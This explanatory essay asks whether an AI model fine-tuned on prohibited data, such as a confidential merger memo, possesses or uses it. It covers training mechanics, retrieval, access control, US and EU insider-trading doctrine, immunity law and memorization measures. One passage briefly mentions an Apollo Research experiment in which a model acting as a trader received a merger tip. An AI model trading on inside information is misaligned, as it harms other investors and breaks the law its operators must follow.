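# Can an AI model act on information it was trained on but forbidden to use?

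## Training, inputs and the question of forbidden information

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models sometimes train them on information that they had no right to obtain, keep, or use for that purpose. This might be a stolen file, a client's secret, or customer records that a company collected for another purpose. Training on the information changes the model, and the change remains when people later ask it questions that contain nothing forbidden. Does the model then possess the information, and does it use that information when it answers? The law on this question is most developed for insider trading. Michael, Griswold and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden, that courts have disagreed on whether traders are liable only if they used secret information or also if they simply knew it when they traded.

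### How training changes a model

Most leading models are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such a network as layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a strength called a weight. Large models have billions of these numbers, which together determine how the model responds to the text it receives.

Nobody sets these numbers by hand. For a language model, a program feeds in a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. It then calculates, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or slightly lower value would have made the right token more likely, and moves every weight a small step in the better direction. With θ for the full list of weights, L for the penalty on wrong predictions and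 η for the size of the step, the simplest version of the rule is:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∇L(θ(old))

The term ∇L, the gradient, holds one slope for each weight: how fast the penalty rises as that weight grows.

The training program processes text in batches. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained small models of 124 million weights in 9,536 steps, with batches of 256 rows of 1,024 tokens. At every step, the program added up the gradients from all 256 rows and changed the weights once. A document that fills one row therefore shares that change with 255 other rows, and every later step starts from the resulting weights. The finished model has no separate entry for the document that an engineer could open or delete, although models can sometimes reproduce passages of their training text, a form of memorization.

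Developers usually train models in stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months, runs through billions or trillions of examples and produces a general base model. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) defines fine-tuning as continuing the training of such a model on a smaller dataset for a particular task. A company might fine-tune a model on its own contracts so that new drafts follow the house template. Fine-tuning uses the same mechanism as pre-training, but with fewer and more specialised documents. After training ends, answering questions, which engineers call inference, does not normally change the model's weights.

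### Two routes into an answer

A model can draw on information from its weights or its input when it answers. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls the first parametric knowledge, which a model acquires in training, and the second contextual knowledge, which a person or software supplies at the time of use. The input includes the user's own words (the prompt) and anything a search adds to them.

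The standard way to add search results to a model's input is retrieval-augmented generation, which Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages and converted each into a list of numbers. For each question, their system used these numbers to find the few passages that matched best, then gave them to the model with the question. An engineer can read the retrieved passages and replace the collection when the world changes, which is harder to do with information stored in the model's weights.

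It is hard to tell from an answer alone whether the information came from the input or the weights. When Lewis and colleagues' system wrote the title of a Hemingway novel, it drew on a particular retrieved passage for the first token but hardly used it for the rest. The researchers gave the same opening, "The Sun", to a model without retrieval, which also completed the title as *The Sun Also Rises*. So even when a document is in the input, much of the answer may come from the weights.

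Information can also pass from a model's inputs into its training. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a method in which a model reads retrieved evidence and teaches a copy of itself, whose added memory component learns to give similar answers without the evidence. A document that a system once looked up can therefore keep influencing its answers after the system stops retrieving it.

### Why document permissions stop only one route

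Companies protect files with access control lists, which name the people who may open each one. Retrieval software can check the list before it puts a document into the model's input, and leave the document out if the user isn't on it. If an administrator removes someone from the list in the morning, the answers that person gets in the afternoon will no longer draw on the document.

With fine-tuning, the software reads the file only during training. Nobody opens the file when people later question the model, so no permission check on it runs. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of Bob, an employee outside the personnel department, who gets access to a model his company fine-tuned on confidential pay policies. Bob still cannot open the policies, but he may get their substance from the model, perhaps in paraphrase and perhaps without trying. Bhatt and colleagues write that such training "flattens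 internal data silos". Output filters do not solve this problem, because they can look for account numbers or medical details but cannot determine whether an answer came from training data that the user may not see.

Their remedy is to restrict a fine-tuned model to people who have permission to read every document in its training set. Under this rule, a company that trained on all its restricted files might find that no employee qualified. Bhatt and colleagues therefore look for combinations of documents and users in which every user may read every document. Microsoft has built a version of this into a product. *Introducing Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning* (Chandra, 2025) describes an automatic comparison between the people who can see the data and the people who can use the model. Withdrawing a document later takes more work. In its guidance for the same product, Microsoft tells customers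 that they must retrain the model if a person whose data went into it makes a valid deletion request.

Other researchers try to build permissions into the model's own operation, because models often "indiscriminately utilize all available information" (*Chain-of-Authorization*, 2026). One option is a separate add-on for each class of permission. According to *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), this works poorly when permissions change. The paper proposes steering the model's internal activity while it is in use instead.

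All of this work concerns who may learn something. Whether someone may act on it is a separate question, and the difference is clearest in trading.

### The merger memo

Suppose an investment firm fine-tunes a trading model on a folder of internal documents. One of them, a confidential memo by bankers, describes a planned merger in which a larger company will buy company A for well above its current share price. The memo is material nonpublic information (MNPI), meaning information that is important to investors but not public. Months later, while the merger is still secret, the firm runs the model on only public share prices and published news. This is a clean input because it contains none of the prohibited data. The model recommends buying A, and a portfolio manager who has never read the memo buys the shares.

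Gesmer's *AI, MNPI, and the SEC*, a law firm article, discusses almost exactly this question: whether a firm whose traders rely on a model trained on material nonpublic information (MNPI) is in effect trading on MNPI, even if no human ever reviewed the confidential data. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had not brought a case on that theory when the article appeared.

Manabat (2026), in *Artificial Insider*, describes a better-known experiment by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which a model acting as a trader received a merger tip in a message from a colleague. The experimenters had put the tip in the model's input, so they knew which share to watch, and anyone with the message log could find it. In the memo case, by contrast, a complete log of the model's inputs would show only prices and news.

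Bhatt and colleagues' access rule would not help either, because it would limit use of the model to people with permission to read the memo. Those are mainly the people working on the merger, who especially should not be buying shares in A.

It is also impossible to tell from the recommendation alone whether the memo caused it. Training on the memo may have shifted the model's weights so that it associates company A with rising prices, but the public news may also have been enough to produce the recommendation. Analysts lawfully combine public information with unimportant private information to assess a company's prospects, a practice known as the mosaic theory. Michael and colleagues expect language models to extend this practice by finding patterns across large and varied datasets. A good guess about a merger is therefore weak evidence of a leak. The memo and the news can also both contribute,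 with the memo adding a little to news that was almost enough by itself.

### Three kinds of prohibition

Why it was wrong to have the memo in the folder depends on how the firm obtained it. Three prohibitions are easy to confuse here.

Sometimes a firm should never have obtained the data. Manabat cites the case of Dorozhko, a hacker who stole a company's unreleased earnings report and traded less than an hour later. His wrongdoing began when he took the report, before he traded. Similarly, if a firm receives a stolen memo, it should not read it, and training a model on the memo adds to a breach that has already happened.

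A firm is allowed to hold other data but not to use it. O'Hagan, a partner in a law firm, traded on information about a possible takeover bid that one of the firm's clients was planning. The firm held the information properly, but O'Hagan was not working on the deal and had no proper use for it. In 1997 the US Supreme Court accepted that trading in breach of a duty to the source can be fraud. Financial firms try to prevent such cases with ethical walls, which keep one department's information from another. The memo would fall under this prohibition if the firm had once considered lending money for the merger, declined, and left the papers in its archive.

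Other data come with permission for only one purpose. Virtu Financial carried out share orders for large institutions, so it held detailed records of their trades. It also traded on its own account. The SEC alleged that Virtu had failed to adequately safeguard those records from its own traders, and the case ended with a $2.5 million civil penalty, as Gesmer reports. Commercial data licences and confidentiality agreements often set similar limits. If the firm in the example is still arranging a loan for the merger, its lending staff may use the memo to price the loan, but its traders may not use it to buy A.

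If a model is trained on stolen data, the breach occurs before training. If the firm may hold the data but not use it, the timing of the breach depends largely on whether fine-tuning is itself a use. One could argue that weights nobody runs are like another archived copy of the data. The counterargument is that the firm fine-tunes to get better answers, so it has already used the data by training on it. Where the permission covers a single purpose, the same weights may be lawful in one department and unlawful in another. For example, a model that lending staff fine-tuned to price loans may break no rule until someone connects it to the trading desk. Nothing in the weights shows this change, so Michael and colleagues advise firms to record each restricted dataset's source, the limits on its use, the securities it affects and the date it arrived. The date matters because old information is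 less likely to be important to investors.

### The twin model

Under any of these prohibitions, one can ask whether the memo made a difference. The natural comparison is with a twin model trained in the same way on the same data minus the prohibited part. The central question is whether the twin, with the same prices and news, would have given the same answer. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) framed this kind of comparison in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, asking how a model's predictions change if its developers leave one document out of training.

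Models often answer with some randomness, so comparing probabilities is better than comparing single replies. Let x be the day's prices and news, p(x) the probability that the firm's model recommends buying A, and q(x) the same probability for the twin. The memo's effect on that day's recommendation is p(x) − q(x). If p is 0.60 and q is 0.58, the firm would very probably have received the same advice without the memo. If q is instead 0.05, the memo accounts for most of the probability that the firm's model recommends A.

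Training two models in the same way is difficult because training involves chance, both in the order of the documents and, for a model trained from scratch, in the starting weights. Two runs on identical data can produce different models, and a careless researcher would attribute the difference to the memo. To prevent this, Speck and Shepard fixed the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices. They confirmed on two machines that their paired runs were identical to the last bit through step 199. At step 200, one row of text differed. They replaced the row rather than deleting it because deletion could have moved other text into different batches. Testing a single insertion required two complete training runs, which is why researchers usually estimate such effects instead.

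The investment firm's task is easier in one respect. If the memo entered only in fine-tuning, the firm can repeat just that stage from the same base model, provided it kept the model, the folder, the order of the documents and the settings. It must also decide which material counts as prohibited. Suppose the folder also held an analyst's email summarising the memo. A twin trained without the memo but with the email would still have learned of the merger, and the comparison would wrongly suggest that the secret had no effect.

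### Cause and responsibility

The twin shows what caused the purchase of A, but legal responsibility for the purchase is a separate question and may not follow from the cause. Michael and colleagues, writing in July 2026, knew of no reported case on insider trading by or through an AI model. They look for responsibility in the people and firms around the model, asking who approved the data, whether anyone knew that it included MNPI, and whether a person reviewed the model's output.

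Suppose the twin would not have recommended A, but nobody at the firm knew or had reason to suspect that the memo was in the folder. The memo caused the purchase, but it may be hard to find anyone with the knowledge or intent that insider trading law requires. Now suppose the twin would have recommended A just as strongly, but the head of trading had read the memo and approved the purchase anyway. Training on the memo made no difference to the advice, but the firm may still be liable under a rule based only on what the trader knew. US brokers and investment advisers must also maintain reasonable safeguards against the misuse of MNPI, whether or not anybody trades on it.

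Taint can be causal, meaning that the prohibited data affected the model or its outputs, or legal, meaning that somebody's right to use them is defective. The two problems can involve different companies when an outside supplier trains the model. If the supplier trained it on one client's secrets and sold it to another, the supplier would have the records needed to build a twin, but the buyer would have made the trade and may never have heard of the memo.

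## Possession and use in the law

Suppose a human analyst reads the merger memo. Two months later, while the merger is still secret, she recommends buying company A and says that the public news alone persuaded her. Under a possession standard, she is liable if she knowingly held the information when she acted, so her explanation does not matter. Under a use standard, she is liable only if the information helped cause her recommendation. Her explanation is a defence if it is true, and the dispute is over who must prove it.

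US judges have had to choose between these standards with little guidance from Congress. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 forbids deceptive devices in connection with buying or selling securities, and the SEC's Rule 10b-5 forbids fraud in similar terms. Neither mentions insider trading, so courts had to explain how a silent trade on an anonymous exchange can deceive anyone. *Duty Bound* (Sack and Ronald, 2024) traces the answer to two Supreme Court cases. In *Chiarella* (1980), the Court based the offence on a duty of trust that company insiders owe to shareholders. Insiders deceive shareholders by trading without disclosing what they know, which lawyers call the classical theory. *O'Hagan* (1997), the case of the law firm partner, added the misappropriation theory, under which an outsider deceives whoever entrusted the information to him. The analyst, who read a client's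 memo, falls under this second theory. Under either theory, the government must also prove scienter, an intent to deceive or defraud, which many courts interpret to include recklessness.

### A planned sale and a board meeting

The most thorough early ruling on the choice between possession and use is *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Adler* (1998), decided by the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. It concerns Harvey Pegram, a founder and director of the electronics manufacturer Comptronix, who attended a board meeting on 14 September 1989. According to the revised minutes, which Pegram said the chief executive had doctored, the board heard that the company's largest customer would cancel or sharply reduce its orders and that the share price would probably fall when the news came out. Pegram sold 20,000 shares between 19 and 26 September. The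 company announced the falling orders on 6 October, and within two trading days a share that had cost $3.63 was worth only $2.63. By the SEC's calculation, Pegram had avoided a loss of $17,625.

Pegram replied that he had planned the sale before the meeting, to buy an eighteen-wheel truck for his son's business. His stockbroker swore that on 1 September they had discussed selling 20,000 shares, and the company's general counsel had approved a sale in August. An agreement with the underwriters had barred directors from selling until mid-September, which explained the timing. He also kept almost all of his 869,897 shares. The judge ruled for Pegram without a trial. On appeal, the SEC argued that the plan did not matter because Pegram knew the bad news when he sold.

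The Eleventh Circuit called the issue "a difficult and close question", but rejected the SEC's rule and adopted a use test. To partly ease the SEC's difficulties, the court allowed a strong inference that an insider who trades while holding MNPI used it. The insider may rebut the inference with evidence that the information did not cause the trade, and the jury then weighs all the evidence. The inference gets the SEC's case to a jury, but the SEC must still persuade the jury that the insider used the information. The court noted that the SEC could write a rule placing that burden on the insider if the inference proved too weak.

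Pegram did not win under this test. The court called his evidence of a plan strong, but thought a jury could still find that the news had made him sell sooner or changed the price he would accept. This narrows the defence a good deal, because a director who decided in August to sell some shares can still use secret information in September to choose the day.

In a second set of sales, the parties disagreed even about whether Pegram had the information. By November 1992 he had left the company. On 15 November its board learned of suspected accounting fraud. At 7:53 the next morning, Pegram telephoned Richard Adler, a director and old friend, for 72 seconds. He rang his wife at 7:55, and at about 8:07 she told their broker to sell 50,000 shares. The couple had sold 150,000 by the time the company disclosed the fraud and the price fell 72 per cent. They showed that a tax planner had calculated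 the tax on a sale of exactly that size in August, and that a death in the family had delayed the sale. They had also kept about 250,000 shares, which lost some $4 million in value. The court held that a jury could infer from the calls that Pegram had the information, and from his having it that he used it, but could also reject both inferences. The first jury had failed to agree. Horwich's *The Myriad Ways SEC Rule 10b5-1 Is Invalid* records that no second jury ruled on Pegram because his case settled.

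### Teicher and Smith

Five years earlier, the Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, had leaned towards possession in *United States v. Teicher* (1993). Victor Teicher and Ross Frankel traded in the shares of takeover targets. A lawyer at a firm that advised on takeovers had passed information about its clients' plans to Teicher and to a man who worked under Frankel. According to *Insider Trading* (Neumann, 2001), the judge told the jury that the government need not prove that the defendants traded because of the information, only that they traded while knowingly in possession of it. The defendants objected that this instruction would convict someone who merely completed a purchase he had lawfully planned before the tip arrived.

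The Second Circuit gave several reasons for favouring the possession standard, but said it did not need to decide because any error in the instruction was harmless. The Eleventh Circuit therefore called the discussion dicta, meaning remarks that are unnecessary to a court's result and do not bind later courts. It added that the Second Circuit had considered the defendants' supposed motives and disbelieved them, as a court does under a use test.

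Later commentators nevertheless say the Second Circuit has held that possession is enough. Nelson writes in *Scienter Potentia Est* that the court's subsequent rulings, including *United States v. Royer* (2008), made the reasoning in *Teicher* binding law. Horwich doubts that *Royer* did this. The judge in that case had told the jury to convict only if the information "in some way informed the investment decision", so on Horwich's reading the appeals court again did not need to choose between possession and use.

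In *United States v. Smith*, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, considered whether a criminal conviction requires proof of actual use. Richard Smith, a vice president of the software firm PDA Engineering, had left a colleague a voicemail saying that he would "short the stock because I know it's going to go down", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Conviction Upheld in PDA Insider-Trading Case* (1998). Shorting a stock means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Prosecutors seldom have such direct evidence of why somebody traded.

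The Ninth Circuit decided that the government must prove use. It could not adopt the inference from *Adler*, a civil case, because a court may not presume an element of a crime against the accused. It expected prosecutors to be able to prove use with circumstantial evidence, and Nelson quotes its example of a person who has never invested, learns a secret, and puts a large sum into risky options the next day. Smith still lost his appeal, because the trial judge had told the jurors that they could convict him only if he sold because of the information, and not merely because he knew it when he sold.

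The decision still stands. The Supreme Court declined to review it in 1999, according to a later Justice Department brief to the Court. Neumann lists it as reversed on other grounds in 2001, but that is probably a mistake, since the brief cites rulings as late as 2014 and shows no reversal, and Nelson treats *Smith* as the Ninth Circuit's current law.

### How much influence counts as use

A use test must also specify how much the information has to contribute to the decision, and there is no agreed answer. According to Horwich, the SEC said in 1971 that the information must be a factor in the decision, while one commissioner wanted proof that it had substantially contributed. At the trial of the hedge fund manager Raj Rajaratnam, the judge told the jury that a factor "however small" was enough. In 2014, an Illinois judge instead told jurors they could clear a defendant who "would have made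 the exact same trade" without the information. The legal scholar Andrew Verstein has proposed asking which motive was the main one.

The Seventh Circuit considered mixed motives in *SEC v. Lipson* (2002). As Nelson recounts, an executive said he had sold shares to give his son cash under an estate plan made two years earlier. The court, which follows the *Adler* approach, observed that he might have wanted both to help his son and to avoid a loss, in which case the lawful purpose would not excuse the unlawful one.

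The choice of test could decide the analyst's case. Suppose the news would have led her to recommend A anyway, but the memo made her more certain. The memo was a small factor in her recommendation, which counts as use under the Rajaratnam instruction. Under the Illinois instruction she could go free, because she would have made the same recommendation without the memo. A twin model allows the same comparison for a machine.

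### The SEC's rule

In 2000, after the government had lost the legal argument in both *Adler* and *Smith*, the SEC adopted Rule 10b5-1. The rule appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*, and it forbids trades "on the basis of" MNPI in breach of a duty. A trade is on the basis of the information if the trader "was aware of the material nonpublic information" when making it. That is close to a possession standard, though the SEC avoided the word "possession". The SEC explained in its 2000 release that "aware" means having knowledge.

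A person can escape liability by showing that the trade was fixed in advance. Before becoming aware of the information, they must have signed a binding contract, instructed someone else to trade, or adopted a written plan. The arrangement must state the amount, price and date, contain a "written formula or algorithm, or computer program" that determines them, or leave the person no later influence over the trades. The person must also have acted in good faith. Since 2022, directors and officers have had to wait at least 90 days after adopting a plan before the first trade, and most other people 30 days. Changing the amount, price or timing counts as ending the plan and adopting a new one. The computer program clause protects a person who learns inside information after fixing the program, but it does not address the case where the program itself has learned the information.

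Firms have a separate defence for cases in which one department knows something another does not. The firm must show that the person who made the investment decision was unaware of the information. It must also show that it had reasonable policies to prevent unlawful trading by the people who make these decisions, such as restricting trades in certain shares or keeping the information from those people. The standard example is an ethical wall between lending and trading staff.

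The SEC meant these defences to be the only ones. Nelson describes an employee who decides to sell shares on Friday to pay the deposit on a house, and learns during the week that a competitor is about to buy her company. She has no written plan. Under *Adler* she could call as a witness anyone she had told about the house. Under Rule 10b5-1 she was aware of the merger when she sold, and no defence covers her.

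The SEC already had a stricter rule for tender offers, in which a bidder offers to buy shares directly from a company's shareholders. Once the bidder has taken substantial steps towards making an offer, Rule 14e-3 forbids trading while in possession of material information about it. The Eleventh Circuit noted that *O'Hagan* had upheld this rule because the statute on tender offers lets the SEC prevent fraud by forbidding some acts that are not themselves fraudulent. If the buyer of company A planned to make a tender offer, the analyst's reasons for trading would not help her.

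### How courts have treated the rule

The disagreement continued after Rule 10b5-1. Horwich finds that some judges in SEC cases have applied the awareness test, while others have applied a similar test without mentioning the rule. In criminal cases, a court in Illinois applied the awareness test to an indictment in 2014, but a federal court in Georgia followed *Adler* in 2018, and an appeals court applied a use test when it affirmed a conviction in 2020. The SEC has been inconsistent too. In one case it declined to rely on its own rule, and in another it proposed telling jurors that it had to prove deliberate use.

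Horwich argues that the definition is invalid because Section 10(b) makes it unlawful to "use or employ" a deceptive device, and an agency's rule cannot reach further than its statute. In the 1980s, SEC officials had told Congress that they did not want the phrase "on the basis of" in a statutory definition because it described a use test. The SEC later gave the phrase nearly the opposite meaning. He also objects that the rule treats criminal and civil cases alike, although *Smith* had just held that prosecutors must prove use.

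When Horwich wrote in late 2023, courts still deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright* in June 2024. Sack and Ronald therefore expect closer scrutiny of the SEC's insider trading rules. They cite a prediction that, without *Chevron*, courts would be more likely to adopt a use standard.

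The change may be smaller than this suggests. Under *Loper Bright*, judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, but they must also respect any power Congress has given to an agency, and section 10(b) expressly lets the SEC make rules. A court would still have to decide whether it can be deceptive to trade while knowing inside information but not using it. If the rule were struck down, Horwich expects the law to return to the earlier split between the circuits. Courts in New York would then probably keep the possession standard, which the federal appeals court there favoured before the rule existed. The awareness test was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026.

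### The European presumption

European law avoids much of the American difficulty because it does not rest on fraud. Sack and Ronald explain that the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014 requires no breach of duty. It covers anyone who gets inside information through their work, and anyone else who has it and knows or ought to know that it is inside information. Insider dealing occurs when such a person "possesses inside information and uses that information" to trade.

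The Court of Justice of the European Union had already ruled on the relationship between possessing and using inside information in *Spector Photo Group* (2009), under an earlier directive. Spector, a listed Belgian company, bought its own shares in 2003 for an employee option scheme, shortly before publishing news that raised the price. The Belgian regulator fined the company and one of its managers. The Court held that an insider who possesses inside information and trades in the shares concerned is presumed to have used it, but must be able to rebut the presumption. It noted that the previous directive had contained the words "taking advantage" of information with full knowledge of the facts, and that legislators had since dropped them. The authorities therefore did not have to prove an intention to exploit the information.

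The preamble to the 2014 regulation repeats the *Spector* presumption, which resembles the inference in *Adler*, although the European Court linked it to a different purpose. A court must ask whether the trade undermined equality between investors, so the trader's motives alone do not settle the matter. Article 9 lists conduct that does not by itself count as use, including trades that fulfil an obligation that arose before the person had the information. A firm can also rely on effective internal barriers, provided that neither the person who decided on the trade nor anyone who influenced that person had the information.

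### The argument for a possession standard

Supporters of a possession standard start from the insider's duty to disclose what he knows or abstain from trading. They argue that the duty arises when he learns the information, so trading in silence breaches it whatever his reasons. They add that nobody can set relevant knowledge aside. The Second Circuit wrote in *Teicher* that, unlike a loaded weapon, which may go unused, "material information can not lay idle in the human brain". Finally, only the trader knows why he traded, and he can prepare an innocent explanation in advance. In their view, a rule that ignores motives will catch the guilty and make it clear to honest insiders that they must not trade.

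The Eleventh Circuit answered the point about duty with the SEC's own 1961 decision that introduced "disclose or abstain". In that case, a broker claimed he was only continuing an earlier programme of sales, and the SEC rejected the claim because the evidence did not support it. The SEC would not have needed to look at the evidence if possession alone had been enough.

The claim about the human brain is harder to assess. If it were always true, everyone who traded with a secret would also have used it, and the possession and use standards would reach the same people. But the SEC has described a case in which it is false, where a person decides to trade and learns the secret before the trade goes through. The analyst is in a weaker position because she read the memo before she decided. She cannot know what she would have concluded without it, and she may be sincerely mistaken when she says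 it had no effect.

Difficulty of proof is the strongest of these arguments, as the Eleventh Circuit accepted, but it may justify only a presumption of use. The legal scholar Donald Langevoort, whom Nelson cites, finds that trial courts rarely require the SEC to prove more than possession. If juries readily infer use from possession and suspicious timing, a ban on every trade made with knowledge would lead to few additional convictions of guilty people and would mainly add convictions of people like the employee buying a house.

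### The argument for a use standard

The case for a use standard begins with the statute, which punishes deception. In *Chiarella* the Supreme Court called section 10(b) a catchall, but added that "what it catches must be fraud", and it refused to treat unequal information as fraud in itself. Under the misappropriation theory in *O'Hagan*, the fraud occurs when the trader uses the entrusted information to buy or sell. Someone who would have made the same trade anyway has not used the secret for his own profit, so the statute does not cover his conduct. Horwich compares him to a person who owns a repair manual but ignores it while making the repair.

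The employee's case shows why a possession standard is unfair. News of a takeover usually raises a company's share price, so her inside information was a reason to wait. She sold anyway because she needed the money that week. Under a possession standard, she would still be liable for the sale.

This reasoning works less well for directors and senior officers. The legal scholar Donna Nagy argues that they owe disclosure to their shareholders because of their position, so their silence is deceptive whether or not the secret information influenced their trades. Horwich finds this convincing and would accept a possession standard for such insiders, but he insists on a use standard for everyone else. Under his approach, the possession standard would apply to Pegram's 1989 sale and the use standard to the analyst's trade.

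A trader can also use inside information to decide whether to go ahead with a planned trade. Suppose a director intends to sell shares on Friday and learns confidential news about the company on Wednesday. If the news is bad, he sells as planned and says, truthfully, that he had always meant to. If it is good, he cancels and keeps the shares. Other investors do not have that option, and his plan alone does not show that he would have ignored the news. US law generally does not cover a decision not to trade, because nobody has bought or sold anything. Under the Market Abuse Regulation, however, cancelling or changing an earlier order because of inside information is insider dealing. The option to cancel is a good reason to give more weight to a plan the trader could not change than to one he merely remembers.

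A rebuttable presumption, which Nelson recommends, deals with most of these objections. The government does not have to prove what the employee was thinking, and she can still call her witnesses. But the presumption depends on the assumption that people who know a valuable secret ordinarily act on it, and anyone applying the presumption to a machine would have to justify that assumption separately.

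### Employees who cannot forget

The same problem arises earlier in trade secret law, before anyone has misused a secret. When a manager joins a competitor, her former employer may fear that she will use its confidential plans even if she tries not to. Some US courts will then restrict her new job under a doctrine called inevitable disclosure.

The leading case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond*, which the Seventh Circuit decided in 1995. William Redmond ran PepsiCo's business in California and knew its pricing and marketing plans for the coming year. Quaker Oats hired him to work on Gatorade and Snapple, which competed with PepsiCo's drinks. He had signed a confidentiality agreement, and PepsiCo did not show that he had taken documents or told Quaker anything. The court still upheld an order that kept him out of the new job for about five months. It reasoned that he would rely on what he knew when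 he made decisions for Quaker, unless he had "an uncanny ability to compartmentalize information". It also gave weight to the trial judge's finding that Redmond had not been candid about his move.

*Teicher* made this claim about the human brain to judge a past trade, while here the court used it to predict what an employee would do. The court could keep the remedy short because the secrets were plans for a particular year and would soon lose their value. But the remedy restricted an employee who had not yet done anything with the information, and others have found that burden too great. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a California appeals court rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine because it would in effect impose a ban on competing that the employee had never agreed to. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a court may not stop someone from taking a job. It may set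 conditions on the job, but only on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely because of what the person knows.

### Testimony that prosecutors must not use

Criminal procedure instead puts the burden of proof on the side that has the information. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to testify against themselves, but the government can compel a witness to speak if it grants immunity. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the witnesses argued that this immunity had to bar any prosecution for the matters they discussed. The Supreme Court held that it only had to bar prosecutors from using the testimony or anything derived from it, because the witness would then be in substantially the same position as if he had stayed silent. Once a defendant shows that he testified under immunity, the government must prove that all its evidence came from a legitimate source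 wholly independent of the testimony.

The prosecution of Oliver North showed how demanding this can be. North, a Marine officer on the White House's National Security Council staff, had helped run secret arms sales to Iran, and some of the proceeds went to rebels in Nicaragua. In July 1987 he testified to Congress under immunity on national television. Before he testified, the prosecutors sealed the evidence they had gathered and filed it with the court, and they avoided coverage of the hearings. A jury convicted North on three counts in 1989.

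The federal appeals court in Washington set the convictions aside the following year. The prosecutors had shielded themselves from North's testimony, but many of their witnesses had watched or read it. The court held that a witness uses immunised testimony if it refreshes his memory or leads him to change his account, even if the prosecutor has never heard it. It ordered the trial judge to examine the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line. At the new hearing in 1991, Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser, said that North's testimony had influenced his own. The prosecutors then dropped the case.

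Courts still disagree about whether a prosecutor who has seen immunised testimony can bring the case. In *United States v. McDaniel* (1973), the Eighth Circuit overturned a conviction because the prosecutor had read the defendant's immunised testimony before charging him, and the court did not believe that the prosecutor could have put it out of his mind. The Second Circuit was less strict in *United States v. Mariani* (1988), where it refused to bar a prosecution merely because the testimony might have slightly influenced a prosecutor's thinking. The Second Circuit thought traders could not possess information without using it, but it was willing to let prosecutors know some things they could not use, provided that the evidence had an independent source.

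A witness's assurance that forbidden testimony did not influence him may not be enough to prove it. In *United States v. Allen* (2017), two former bank traders had given compelled testimony to a British regulator, and a man who later became a key witness against them had read it closely. He told the American court that it had not affected him. The Second Circuit could compare his evidence with what he had told the regulator before reading the testimony, and found that it had changed in ways that hurt the defendants. The court held that a bare denial could not meet the government's burden in those circumstances, and ordered the charges dismissed.

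## Whether a model possesses its training data

To decide whether the human analyst had the merger information, a court can ask whether she read the memo. Asking whether a model was trained on the memo is less useful. Training changes the weights, but they may then hold the memo word for word, only the buyer's name, or nothing that anyone could recover. Before saying that a model possesses the memo, one has to specify what the weights must retain and how to test for it.

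Researchers usually discuss whether a model possesses its training data as a question of memorization. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes memorization from extraction. Extraction means that a model outputs specific training text in an answer. Memorization is broader and covers any case in which someone could reconstruct the text by examining the model, even if the model never outputs it.

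### How researchers measure memorization

The simplest test is to give a model the start of a training document and see whether it produces the rest. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a passage extractable if the model reproduces it exactly when prompted with the words that preceded it in the training data. The model must use greedy decoding, which means always picking the most likely next token. In the paper's example, the training data contain the sentence "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model outputs the number when prompted with "My phone number is".

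This test gives only a yes or a no, although models in ordinary use choose among likely tokens partly at random. Cooper and colleagues instead calculate how likely a model is to produce the passage. They take a stretch of 100 tokens, z, and multiply the probabilities that the model gives to each token in the second half:

p(z) = P(z₅₁ | z₁…z₅₀) × P(z₅₂ | z₁…z₅₁) × … × P(z₁₀₀ | z₁…z₉₉)

Because the token probabilities are multiplied together, a model that gives each of the 50 tokens a probability of 90 per cent gives the whole passage a probability of only about 0.5 per cent. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if p(z) is at least 0.1 per cent, which still requires about 87 per cent per token on average.

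A high probability does not always mean that the model has seen the text. A model can add two numbers correctly without having met that sum before. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore compare the model with a reference model, which stands for what one could predict from general knowledge of the language. They measure the difference in bits:

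unintended memorization of x = log₂ [p(x under the model) / p(x under the reference)]

Suppose a reference model that never saw the merger memo gives a sentence from the memo a probability of 1 in 2⁶⁰, and the firm's model gives it 1 in 2²⁰. The firm's model then holds 40 bits of information about that sentence, even though it would produce the sentence only about once in a million attempts. If the reference model gives the sentence a higher probability than the firm's model does, the firm's model is counted as holding zero bits.

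Counterfactual memorization, which Zhang and colleagues defined, replaces the single reference with many models that differ in whether they trained on the document:

mem(x) = average of M(f, x) over models trained with x − average of M(f, x) over models trained without x

Here f is a trained model, and M(f, x) is the share of tokens in document x that it predicts correctly from the text before them. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, giving every model a random quarter of the documents. A news item in capital letters about job discrimination scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it correctly predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens than models that were not. An article about share options scored 0.04 because it followed a template, and models that had not trained on it had learned the same wording from other articles.

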